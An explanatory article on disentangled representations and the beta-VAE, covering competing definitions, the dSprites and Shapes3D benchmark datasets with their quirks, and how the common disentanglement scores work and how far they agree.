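# Beta-VAE disentanglement and the dSprites and Shapes3D benchmarks

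## What is a disentangled representation?

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data in which each number tracks one property. For a picture of a single object, one number might represent its size and another its colour, and changing the object's colour would leave the size number unchanged. The beta-VAE is a neural network designed to learn such a description from unlabelled images. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *β-VAE* as a small change to an older model, the variational autoencoder. Researchers often test it and its many successors on dSprites and Shapes3D, two sets of computer-drawn images whose properties are all recorded.

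Disentangled representations are appealing partly for practical reasons. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that learns several tasks from the same camera. The robot needs to know an object's shape and position to grasp it, but not its colour, whereas pointing at all the red objects requires colour and position. If the robot represents each property separately, it can use a small, stable part of the representation for each task and ignore the rest.

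### Images and their generative factors

In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) describe an image as the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials. The brightness of any one pixel depends on all of these at once. Shadows, for example, fall across objects and create the look of edges where there are none.

A generative factor is a property, such as object scale or wall hue, that was set when an image was made. Higgins and colleagues imagine a simulator that takes a list of factor values and returns an image. If shape, colour and size are independent settings, a simulator that can draw a small green apple can also draw a small red one or a big green one. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the same process in two steps,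 first sampling the factor values from a distribution and then sampling an image given those values. Learning a disentangled representation means reversing this process using only the images.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an image to a code, which is a short list of numbers, and the decoder maps the code back to an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output resembles the input. Each number in the code is called a latent, and ten latents is a standard choice in this literature. Because the code is far smaller than the image, the encoder has to keep what matters for redrawing the image. But nothing in this setup gives any single latent a meaning because, as Suter and colleagues point out, the decoder can undo any reversible scrambling of the code and produce exactly the same reconstruction.

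The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds noise to the code. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σ × ε,

where ε is a fresh random draw from the standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1). The randomness enters from outside, so z still changes smoothly with μ and σ, and ordinary gradient training can adjust both. The resulting distribution of codes for one image is the posterior. Each latent gets its own independent noise, which makes this a diagonal posterior; Kingma and Welling describe it in a footnote as a simplifying choice. When researchers later want a single code per image, they usually drop the noise and take the means.

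The model also has a prior, a fixed distribution that training pushes the codes towards. In the standard VAE, each latent has an independent standard Gaussian prior.

Kingma and Welling wanted a model that gives the training images high probability. Computing that probability exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible code, which is intractable with a neural network decoder. They instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed the log-probability of the image:

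objective = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, q(z|x) the posterior and p(z) the prior, and E averages over the noise. The expression p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so the expectation rewards good reconstruction. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. For a single latent it has a simple closed form, and the full penalty adds it up over all latents:

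KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

The μ² term penalises codes far from zero. The σ² term penalises noise that is too wide, and the −log σ² term penalises noise that is too narrow, growing without limit as σ approaches zero. The sum of the two noise terms is smallest at σ = 1, where it equals 1, so subtracting 1 makes the minimum of the whole expression zero.

If a latent has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, its penalty is zero, but the decoder receives only noise from it. If a latent places one image at μ = 2 with σ = 0.1, the penalty for that image is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Training therefore favors a precise latent only when the precision improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. The beta-VAE multiplies the penalty by a weight, beta, which is 1 in the ordinary VAE.

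### Same information, no meaning

Higgins and colleagues give what has become the usual definition: in a disentangled representation, single latents are sensitive to changes in single generative factors and relatively invariant to changes in the others. They credit it to the review by Bengio and colleagues, whose discussion of disentangling is looser. Bengio and colleagues want a representation that separates as many factors as possible while discarding little information, and they expect some factors, such as an object's position in space, to need a group of numbers. Bengio came closer to the later wording in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), where he wrote that a simple transformation of the representation, ideally one that uses only a few of its elements, should be enough to predict each factor.

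That last condition, few elements per factor, carries most of the weight. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show why with a model of faces. Suppose the model has a perfect code, with one latent for the angle of the face (a), one for skin brightness (s) and one for hair length (h). Now replace the three latents with these mixtures:

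- latent 1 = 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h
- latent 2 = 0.25a + 0.75s − 0.61h
- latent 3 = −0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h

This is a rotation of a three-dimensional space. A decoder that first undoes the rotation redraws every face exactly as before, so the code has lost no information. But turning the head while keeping skin and hair fixed now changes all three latents, and no latent matches an attribute a person would name. Raising latent 1 by one unit, for example, turns the face, brightens the skin and lengthens the hair.

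Checking whether the latents are statistically independent does not expose the problem. The usual measure here is total correlation, the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their separate distributions:

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

Total correlation is zero when the latents are independent. If a, s and h are independent standard Gaussians, then so are the three mixtures, and total correlation is zero for both codes. The standard Gaussian prior doesn't distinguish the codes either, because rotation leaves it unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, with such a prior, rotating the code and counter-rotating the decoder leaves the general VAE objective unchanged. They conclude that nobody can claim the objective was designed to disentangle. The diagonal posterior breaks the symmetry, which is the "accident" in their title, "Variational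 Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)".

Mutual information does detect the problem. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, including through nonlinear relationships, and is zero only when the two are independent. A latent that identifies which of three equally common shapes an image contains has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of mutual information with shape. Latent 1 shares information only with face angle in the original face code, but with all three factors after the rotation. Calculating its mutual information with face angle requires the true face angles, whereas total correlation can be calculated from the codes alone. A training method without labels can therefore penalise total correlation, as Kim and Mnih do in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), but it cannot directly reward agreement with the factors.

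Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) run into the same difficulty. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and describes each data point by its position along them. These features are uncorrelated, but the direction of greatest variance may well mix several properties. ICA assumes that the data mix independent, non-Gaussian sources, and tries to recover those sources. The sources must be non-Gaussian because, as with the faces, rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so the data can't reveal the original directions. ICA provably works when the mixing is linear, but Locatello and colleagues note that similar guarantees are generally unavailable for nonlinear mixing, and images depend on their factors in a very nonlinear way. Higgins and colleagues conclude more generally that a code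 with independent latents need not be disentangled.

People often judge disentanglement by inspecting latent traversals. A traversal starts from the code of one image, moves a single latent through a range such as −3 to 3 while holding the rest fixed, and decodes an image at each step. If the object grows along the row and nothing else changes, the observer labels that latent "size". Traversals are popular because they are easy to produce and need no labels, but they are weak evidence. They cover a handful of starting images and depend on what the observer happens to notice. They also test only the decoder, so a clean row of pictures does not establish that the encoder keeps the size latent constant when the colour of a real input changes. Chen and colleagues, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), accept traversals only as qualitative illustration.

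### Definitions that disagree

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the usual definition that the literature often conflates. The first is that changing a single latent should correspond to a change in a single factor, and the second is that changing a single factor should change a single latent. A representation can satisfy one without the other. If two latents both encode horizontal position, each latent concerns only one factor, but moving the object horizontally changes both latents. If one latent encodes a blend of size and brightness, changing either factor changes only that latent, but the latent doesn't represent a single factor.

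Later work gave these requirements separate names:

| Property | Requirement | Rotated face code |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Each latent captures at most one factor | Fails |
| Compactness | A single latent captures each factor | Fails |
| Explicitness | The code retains all the information about the factors | Passes |

Researchers don't use these terms entirely consistently. Some call a representation explicit only if a linear readout can recover the factors, a stricter test that the rotated face code also passes. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) treats modularity and explicitness as the defining properties. Compactness is contested for good reason. For instance, an angle wraps around at 360 degrees, so a sine and a cosine describe it more naturally than one number does.

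Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to settle such arguments by starting from transformations. Their example is a small grid world containing one object, which can move horizontally, move vertically, or change colour. Each kind of change leaves the others alone, so the full set of transformations, which mathematicians call a group, splits into three independent subgroups. A representation f is disentangled with respect to that split if it meets two conditions. Transforming the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching transformation to the code:

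f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every world state w and transformation g. And the code must divide into parts, each of which only one subgroup affects.

A part can contain several latents, so using two numbers to encode an angle is no longer a fault. If one treats position as a single subgroup, any rotation of the two position axes is equally acceptable. Under this definition, no representation could disentangle three-dimensional rotation into three independent factors, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order. This seems the most satisfying account of what a factor is, but someone must choose how to split the group. The same group can often be divided in several ways, some of which mix position with colour, and the paper leaves finding the natural division to future work.

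Suter and colleagues define disentanglement in causal terms. They assume that the factors do not cause one another, though something else may influence several of them at once. For example, if a 3D printer can make certain shapes only in certain colours, shape and colour will be correlated across the printed objects, but repainting an object does not change its shape. They therefore test a representation by intervening on one factor, which should not change the latents that encode the others.

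Correlation causes more trouble for definitions that rely on mutual information. Most bananas are yellow, so even a perfect shape latent carries some information about colour and would score lower on a strict modularity test. Almudévar and Ortega propose requiring instead that the shape latent add no information about colour once the shape is known. They also observe that the factors in many benchmark datasets, including dSprites and Shapes3D, are at least approximately independent. The problem therefore hardly arises on those datasets, though it is very common in photographs.

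### Checking what a unit means

Interpretability research tries to establish what the internal units of a neural network represent, and disentanglement is one of the few areas where such a claim has a precise meaning. Suppose a researcher trains a model on photographs of faces and concludes from a latent traversal that latent 7 encodes hair length. The latent might instead encode gender, which is correlated with hair length in the photographs, or a mix of hair length and face angle. To tell which, the researcher would have to vary hair length while holding every other factor fixed, but nobody recorded the other factors.

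Definitions of disentanglement presuppose that the factors that generated the data are known. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) calls a model completely disentangled when its latents correspond one-to-one with those of a ground-truth model, which is unknown for real data. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors. The test is straightforward with computer-drawn images. One can encode images that differ only in object scale and see which latents change, then fix the scale, vary everything else, and see whether the supposed scale latent stays constant.

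## What do dSprites and Shapes3D contain, and what can be checked with them?

dSprites is a set of 737,280 small black-and-white images, each showing one white shape on a black background. Shapes3D has 480,000 colour images of a simple room with one object in the middle. Each dataset's file stores the factor values alongside the images.

| | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Image format | 64 × 64 pixels, black and white | 64 × 64 pixels, RGB colour |
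| Object shape | 3: square, ellipse, heart | 4: cube, cylinder, sphere, pill |
| Object scale | 6 sizes | 8 sizes |
| Orientation | 40 rotations, 0° to 360° | 15 viewing angles, −30° to 30° |
| Horizontal position | 32 values | constant |
| Vertical position | 32 values | constant |
| Object colour | constant (white) | 10 hues |
| Wall colour | no wall | 10 hues |
| Floor colour | no floor | 10 hues |
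| Total images | 737,280 | 480,000 |

Each total is the number of possible combinations:

- dSprites: 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280
- Shapes3D: 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000

In dSprites, orientation is the shape's rotation within the image plane. In Shapes3D, it is the angle from which the room is viewed. Changing it shifts the walls as well as the object, so the angle is visible even when the object is a sphere.

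The dSprites images come from the original beta-VAE paper. Higgins and colleagues wanted images that varied only in ways they controlled, so that they could compare what models learned with the known factors of variation. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released the images as a separate dataset, *dSprites*, and described it as "a unit test of disentanglement properties of unsupervised models". A software unit test checks that one component works in a simple case. Failing it suggests a problem, but passing it is little evidence that the whole program works.

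Shapes3D followed a year later, when Burgess and Kim (2018) published *3D Shapes Dataset*, which contains the images that Kim and Mnih had used in *Disentangling by Factorising* to test FactorVAE, their successor to the beta-VAE. Burgess and Kim built the scenes in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using an environment from an earlier project on Generative Query Networks.

### A complete grid

Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once in each dataset, so the factors are uniformly distributed and independent, and knowing an object's shape doesn't help predict its size. In dSprites, for example, a third of the images show hearts and a sixth show a shape at the largest scale, so an eighteenth show hearts at the largest scale.

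Neither dataset contains noise, so each combination of factor values produces one image. For dSprites, Matthey and colleagues say they chose the smallest steps between values that still made every image different at the dataset's resolution. Small steps seem to help the beta-VAE. When Higgins and colleagues removed intermediate values, so that neighbouring images differed more, the model's disentanglement score fell. The loss of data alone can't explain the drop, because the model still did well on a subset that kept the small steps but had only about 55% of the images.

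In dSprites, the shape's possible locations fill a square. The dataset's makers expect this to make models more likely to find separate horizontal and vertical latents, as they explain in Google's *dsprites reloading example* (2017), a notebook that shows how to load the file. A disc of locations would have no preferred directions. The shape also stays entirely within the frame in every image.

The images are in a fixed order, and an image's place in the file gives its factor values. For dSprites, counting everything from zero:

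place = 245,760 × shape + 40,960 × scale + 1,024 × rotation + 32 × x + y

Each multiplier is the number of images to move ahead for one step in that factor. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so the next rotation is 1,024 images ahead. A heart (shape 2) at the largest scale (5), with rotation 10 and both positions at 16, is image 707,088. Repeated division recovers the factor values from an image number. Shapes3D works the same way, with orientation changing fastest and floor hue slowest.

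### Checks that known factors allow

Most collections of photographs lack a complete record of what produced each image, so the following checks are impossible on them. There are exceptions, such as MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm with recorded settings.

Researchers can compare every latent with every factor. Higgins and colleagues did this for position by computing the average value of each latent at each of the 1,024 locations. Each average covers 720 images (3 shapes × 6 scales × 40 rotations), which averages out the effects of the other factors. If a latent encodes only horizontal position, a map of its averages changes from left to right and stays constant from top to bottom. A latent that mixes the two directions produces a diagonal pattern. Researchers can also calculate the mutual information between each latent and each factor, and several disentanglement scores use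 the resulting table.

Researchers can also change one factor alone. For example, dSprites contains 40 images of the same heart, at the same size and in the same place, that differ only in rotation. The Shapes3D notebook, *3D Shapes Dataset*, includes a function for the opposite test, which draws batches where one factor stays constant and the rest vary.

The grid provides few images when only two factors vary. In dSprites, varying only scale and orientation gives 6 × 40 = 240 images, and varying only scale and shape gives 18. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found that such small subsets can give misleading results. Latents that the beta-VAE barely used appeared to remove up to 96% of the uncertainty about scale in a subset, compared with at most 20% over the full dataset. They therefore built an image generator that can produce any number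 of images for a chosen pair of factors.

Researchers usually train and score a model on the same grid. Locatello and colleagues, for example, use no separate test set because the grid is the entire population they are interested in. But researchers can also hold out chosen combinations for testing. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) describes a training set without squares in the right half of the frame. That removes 6 × 40 × 16 × 32 = 122,880 combinations, a sixth of dSprites. The model still sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right, so it has seen both the shape and the positions in the missing images. Tonnaer removes a much smaller region, containing small ellipses on the right rotated between 120 and 240 degrees. With a large collection of photographs, it would be hard to prove that a combination was missing from training, let alone find every matching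 picture for the test.

Known factors can also be used to test rules for choosing a model. Someone who trains beta-VAEs on photographs will end up with many models, from different values of beta and different seeds, and must choose one without knowing the factors. One possible rule is to pick the model with the lowest reconstruction error. On dSprites, a researcher can apply that rule without looking at the labels, then use the labels to check whether the chosen model is well disentangled. Locatello and colleagues tested several rules this way, including low reconstruction error and reusing settings that had worked on another dataset. They argue that the choice itself must not use the labels, since a method that needs them to choose a model is no longer unsupervised.

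### Quirks that affect results

Matthey and colleagues list six factors for dSprites, but one of them, colour, is always white, so some papers count six factors and others five. Any score that divides by a factor's uncertainty has to leave colour out, because a constant has zero uncertainty.

Rotation is harder to determine from the image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, while only the heart needs a full turn. A model given a picture of a square therefore has no good way to tell whether the program rotated it by 10 degrees or by 100. *DSReg* (2026) states this formally by noting that, over a full turn, orientation is not a function of the image.

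For the first beta-VAE results, Higgins and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict factor values from the model's code. It identified the correct horizontal position among 32 values 52% of the time, but the correct rotation among 40 only 20% of the time. Symmetry may explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, since rotation also changes few pixels.

*A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) describes the dSprites rotation angles as 40 evenly spaced values from 0 to 2π radians, with both ends included. The gap between neighbouring angles is then 360/39, or about 9.2 degrees. A quarter turn is 9.75 gaps, so no stored image shows the square rotated by exactly 90 degrees, which would look the same as the upright square. The nearest stored rotation is 92.3 degrees, which looks like a square turned by 2.3 degrees. For a square 14 pixels wide, that shifts the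 corners by less than half a pixel, so the two images are nearly identical but need not match exactly.

The first and last rotations in dSprites are 0 and 360 degrees, which are the same angle. A program that adds no noise should draw the same image for both. If so, dSprites has only 39 distinct rotations, and 18,432 of its images (one in forty) are duplicates. But Matthey and colleagues say that all the images differ, which could be true only if the drawing program handled the two angles slightly differently. Readers can check this by comparing images 0 and 39,936 in the file, which show the same square at the first and last rotations. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) rebuild dSprites and avoid the issue by stopping one step before the full turn. They also report visibly jagged edges in the original images, and reduce them by drawing each shape at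 a higher resolution and then shrinking it.

Researchers handle the symmetry in different ways. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes giving squares a quarter turn apart the same orientation label. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only rotations between 0 and 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images. This also discards three-quarters of the hearts, whose rotation was never ambiguous. The restriction does not make the dataset easy. In *DSReg*, which also uses it, a linear readout of the learned code accounts for only about 53% of the variation in the factors.

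Even without these symmetries, rotation is awkward to encode in a single latent because it wraps around. The three hues in Shapes3D are also circular, but its orientation isn't, because it covers only 60 degrees. A model that encodes a hue in one latent can cut the circle, which places two nearly identical reds at opposite ends of the latent's range, or fold it so that different hues share a value.

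Gupta and colleagues observed folding in a beta-VAE that they trained on images varying only in hue and scale. One latent ran from green-cyan to red-magenta in every traversal, passing through either yellow and orange or blue and purple, depending on the starting image. A second latent separated the two routes. A score that requires one latent per factor will penalize this use of two latents for hue.

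Shape has no natural order. dSprites contains nothing between a square and a heart, but the latents are continuous, so a traversal that turns one into the other has to pass through blobs that never occur in the data. *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules* (2021), which trains on sequences of gradually changing images, leaves out shape changes for this reason. Higgins and colleagues exclude shape from their disentanglement score and test only position, scale and rotation. Locatello and colleagues include shape but treat every factor as a set of categories, because the numbers assigned to shapes are arbitrary and fitting a line through them would be meaningless.

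Some factors change far more pixels than others. A dSprites shape covers roughly 80 to 290 of the 4,096 pixels (2% to 7%), depending on its scale. Moving a 200-pixel square to a place where it doesn't overlap its old position changes 400 pixels, because 200 turn black and 200 turn white. Rotating it in place changes at most about 69 pixels, with the maximum at 45 degrees. In Shapes3D, changing the wall or floor hue recolours a large part of the image, while changing the object's shape mostly alters an outline in the centre.

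This matters because a VAE's reconstruction term usually compares images pixel by pixel, so ignoring a factor that changes few pixels raises the reconstruction error only slightly. Higgins and colleagues warn that raising beta can make a model drop such factors. In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, Michlo, Klein and James (2022) measure the average pixel difference as each factor varies and use it to estimate which factors a VAE will learn first.

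The size of these differences can also depend on the other factors. Gupta and colleagues show this for a coloured object on a black background. Changing its hue affects every pixel it covers, but changing its scale affects mainly the pixels along its edge. As the object gets bigger, its area grows faster than its perimeter, so the effect of hue increases relative to that of scale. Hue and scale are statistically independent, but no fixed choice of units makes their effects on the image equal at every size.

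### Color-, Noisy- and Scream-dSprites

Locatello and colleagues created three harder versions of dSprites by adding randomness to each image. The factors and labels are unchanged, but the same factor values can now produce many different images.

Color-dSprites gives the shape a random, fairly pale colour by multiplying the red, green and blue channels by separate random numbers between 0.5 and 1. Noisy-dSprites keeps the shape white and fills the background with random pixel values. Scream-dSprites takes a random 64 × 64 patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, shifts its colours at random, and inverts the colours of the pixels that the shape covers, so the shape is visible only as a negative of the painting.

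The new randomness is not labelled, so a latent in Color-dSprites could encode the shape's colour perfectly and still match none of the recorded factors. The models trained by Locatello and colleagues reconstructed Color-dSprites and Noisy-dSprites images reasonably well, though they left out the noise. On Scream-dSprites, the reconstructions lost the object's shape.

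## How is disentanglement scored, and do the scores agree?

A disentanglement score compares a trained encoder's codes with the recorded factor values and reduces the comparison to one number, where higher is better. It does not use the decoder. Six scores are used most often in the literature. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores measure how the latents respond when one factor is held fixed. The mutual information gap (MIG), DCI disentanglement, SAP and modularity each summarise a table that relates every latent to every factor.

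### Holding one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced the BetaVAE score together with the model. It works as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, say scale.
2. Draw two images that share the same scale, with every other factor chosen at random.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their codes, latent by latent.
4. Repeat for a batch of pairs and average the differences, which gives one number per latent.
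5. Collect many such lists of averages, for all the factors, and train a linear classifier to guess from a list which factor the pairs shared.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new lists. Locatello and colleagues use 64 pairs per list, with 10,000 lists for training and 5,000 for testing. If one latent encodes scale and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever the two images in each pair share a scale, so the classifier can easily identify scale as the shared factor. Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it couldn't do any nonlinear disentangling itself.

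A linear classifier can still do too much. Take the rotated face code from earlier, in which every latent mixes face angle, skin brightness and hair length. If the three attributes are independent standard Gaussians, the average differences come out as follows:

| Attribute the pairs share | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face angle | 0.75 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Skin brightness | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
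| Hair length | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

No entry is near zero, but the three rows differ, so a linear classifier can tell them apart. Random variation makes this harder with small batches, but accuracy approaches 100% as the batches grow, even though no latent in this code corresponds to a single factor.

The batch size therefore matters a good deal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, computed the BetaVAE score of 20 ordinary VAEs at different batch sizes. Larger batches raised the scores, narrowed the gaps between models and changed their ranking. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) lists the choice of classifier and optimiser as other factors, but describes batch size as the most significant.

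In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih describe a worse problem: a model can miss one factor entirely and still get a perfect score. One of their dSprites models used three latents, for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and ignored orientation, yet it scored 100% on those four factors. When the pairs shared a position or a scale, the matching latent had a difference of zero. When they shared an orientation, none of the three differences was zero, so the classifier learned to predict orientation by elimination.

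Their FactorVAE score fixes this. It again draws a batch of images that share one factor, but divides each latent's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset. The classifier receives only the index of the latent with the lowest ratio, and predicts the factor that was most often shared when that latent varied least. This majority vote has no settings to tune. Locatello and colleagues first drop latents that hardly vary over the dataset, since their ratios would be mostly noise.

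Elimination no longer works for the model without an orientation latent. Fixing the orientation leaves all three latents varying as usual, so which one varies least is random. The classifier never predicts "orientation" and gets three of the four factors right, or 75%. The rotated face code also does worse. With large batches, latent 1 varies least when face angle is fixed and latent 2 when skin brightness is fixed, but fixing hair length produces a tie between those two latents. The classifier therefore never predicts "hair length" and scores about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. That score still seems too high for a code that mixes all the factors.

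The FactorVAE score uses only the latent that varies least when one factor is fixed. The score therefore doesn't drop when a factor occupies several latents, or when a latent responds weakly to other factors but still varies least when its own is fixed. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the test by varying one factor, fixing the rest, and recording which latent varies most. Its results with this version agreed better with visual judgements of the models.

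### Comparing every latent with every factor

Chen and colleagues proposed MIG as a score that needs no classifier. For each factor, it takes the mutual information with the most informative latent, subtracts the mutual information with the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy, which is the most information any latent could carry about it:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

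Here K is the number of factors, vₖ is factor k, and the best and second-best latents are chosen separately for each factor.

Scale in dSprites has six equally likely values, so its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If the best latent carries 1.5 nats of information about scale and the second best carries 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3) / 1.79 = 0.67. If the second latent also carried 1.5 nats, the gap would be zero, even though the code would contain at least as much information about scale as before.

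The subtraction is meant to penalize unnecessary duplicates and rotated codes, in which several latents each carry some information about a factor. But it also penalizes some codes that a person could read easily. Suppose two latents hold the sine and cosine of an object's rotation, and the object has no symmetry and takes 40 evenly spaced rotations. The entropy of rotation is ln 40, or 3.69 nats. The sine alone narrows the rotation to two candidates in nearly every case, which gives 3.03 nats of information, and the cosine gives the same amount. The gap is therefore zero, even though the two values together give the exact angle. With four factors and perfect scores on the other three, MIG would be 0.75. In a trained model, the information in the two latents would differ slightly, so the gap would be near zero.

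Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained 200 beta-VAEs on dSprites and looked for models on which MIG and the BetaVAE score disagreed. The model with the largest disagreement beat 75% of the others on the BetaVAE score but only 26% on MIG. Two of its latents encoded rotation, turning the shape in opposite directions. They count the disagreement against the BetaVAE score, and they have a good case because the model also mixed the two position factors, though it is more debatable whether the duplicate rotation latents are a fault.

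MIG also has a problem with rotation on dSprites. Chen and colleagues found that latents give the same value to rotations that look alike, which lowers their mutual information with the recorded angle. If the symmetries of the square and ellipse were exact in the images, even an ideal latent could score at most 0.81 on rotation. They acknowledge this possible drawback of MIG but expect such redundant values only in simple datasets.

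MIG also doesn't check whether two factors share the same best latent. For example, a latent could equal 6 × shape + scale, with both factors counted from zero. Each of its 18 values identifies one shape and one scale. If no other latent carries information about either factor, both factors get a perfect score of 1, even though the latent mixes them.

DCI disentanglement looks for exactly that fault. Eastwood and Williams proposed it in 2018 as one of three measures, the others being completeness and informativeness. The usual version trains a separate predictor for each factor, with all the latents as inputs, and extracts how much the predictor relied on each latent. Locatello and colleagues use gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The results fill a table R, where Rⱼₖ is the importance of latent j for predicting factor k. The score is then

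Pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σₘ Rⱼₘ

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ Pⱼₖ log_K Pⱼₖ

DCI disentanglement = Σⱼ ρⱼ Dⱼ

where m runs over the factors and ρⱼ is latent j's share of all the importance in the table. The sum in the second line is minus the entropy of latent j's importances, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A latent that matters for one factor therefore gets Dⱼ = 1, and a latent that matters equally for all of them gets 0. With five factors, importances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.80, and an even split between two factors gives 0.57. So the latent that mixes shape and scale scores about 0.57, if the trees rely on it equally for both.

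The sine and cosine latents each score 1 for disentanglement, since each matters only for rotation. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor across the latents, so rotation scores only 0.70 when its importance is split evenly between two of ten latents. Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating representations, still reports all three scores alongside MIG and SAP.

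SAP (separated attribute predictability) resembles MIG, but it scores each latent by how well it alone predicts a factor instead of by mutual information. It then averages the gap between the best and second-best latents across factors. The original version uses linear regression for continuous factors, while Locatello and colleagues use a linear classifier for all factors. A linear classifier with a single input has trouble picking out values from the middle of a range, such as the 16th of 32 positions, so SAP can be low even for a latent that orders the positions perfectly.

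Modularity goes back to Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*. Writing mⱼₖ for the mutual information between latent j and factor k, and mⱼ* for the largest of these values, the score for one latent is

1 − Σ mⱼₖ² / ((K − 1) mⱼ*²)

where the sum leaves out the latent's best factor. The overall score is a plain average over latents. As *GDLAM* (2026) puts the two extremes, a latent that is equally informative about every factor scores 0, and one that is informative about exactly one factor scores 1. Between them the score is lenient. The latent that mixes shape and scale gets 0.91 with five factors, and the rotated face code gets 0.66.

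Modularity can also be high when the code has lost most of its information. Ridgeway and Mozer therefore pair it with a score for explicitness, which they measure with a linear classifier. In their experiments with the beta-VAE, raising beta improved modularity but worsened explicitness.

| Score | What it rewards | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | A distinctive pattern of latent differences for each fixed factor | Mixing across latents; one missing factor |
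| FactorVAE | A different most-constant latent for each factor | Duplicate latents; weak responses to other factors |
| MIG | One latent that is far more informative about a factor than the next | Several factors sharing one latent |
| SAP | One latent that predicts a factor far better than the next | Several factors sharing one latent; relationships a linear predictor can't use |
| DCI disentanglement | Latents that each matter for one factor | A factor spread over several latents |
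| Modularity | Latents that are each informative about one factor | A factor spread over several latents, or missing |

### How far the scores agree

Researchers usually compare two scores by ranking many models with each and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Kim and Mnih got 0.44 for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores and call this fairly high, but two scores with that correlation can still often disagree about which of two models is better.

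Locatello and colleagues compared all six scores using more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Every score except modularity correlated strongly with the others on dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, but only mildly on the remaining datasets, including Shapes3D. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores correlated closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

In another experiment, they picked the training settings with the best result on one score, then compared a model trained with those settings from a new seed against a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset, the model with the picked settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time when judged by the same score, but only 62.6% of the time when judged by a different one. Chance would give roughly 50%, so changing the score removed much of the advantage.

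*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer follow-up by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), examines where the differences come from. It includes two Shapes3D models whose latent traversals look about equally good. The first scores higher on MIG (0.66 vs. 0.33), but the second scores higher on DCI disentanglement (0.94 vs. 0.77). On inspection, the second may well be more disentangled, because one latent in the first also changes the object's shape slightly.

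Each table-based score is computed by filling in a table and then summarising it, and the follow-up separates these two steps. When the researchers applied every summary to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. This is as their definitions suggest, since the first three measure whether a factor is spread over several latents, and DCI disentanglement measures whether a latent is shared by several factors. In the overall comparison, MIG was therefore close to DCI disentanglement and far from SAP largely because of how each score's table is filled in.

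The scores also agree partly because of the models they were tested on. Locatello and colleagues found that their VAEs tended either to encode each factor in one latent or to mix many factors across many latents. Both kinds of score are high in the first case and low in the second. Cases where the scores would differ, such as a single factor spread neatly over two latents, were less common. The scores may therefore correlate strongly on these VAEs but disagree on another type of model.

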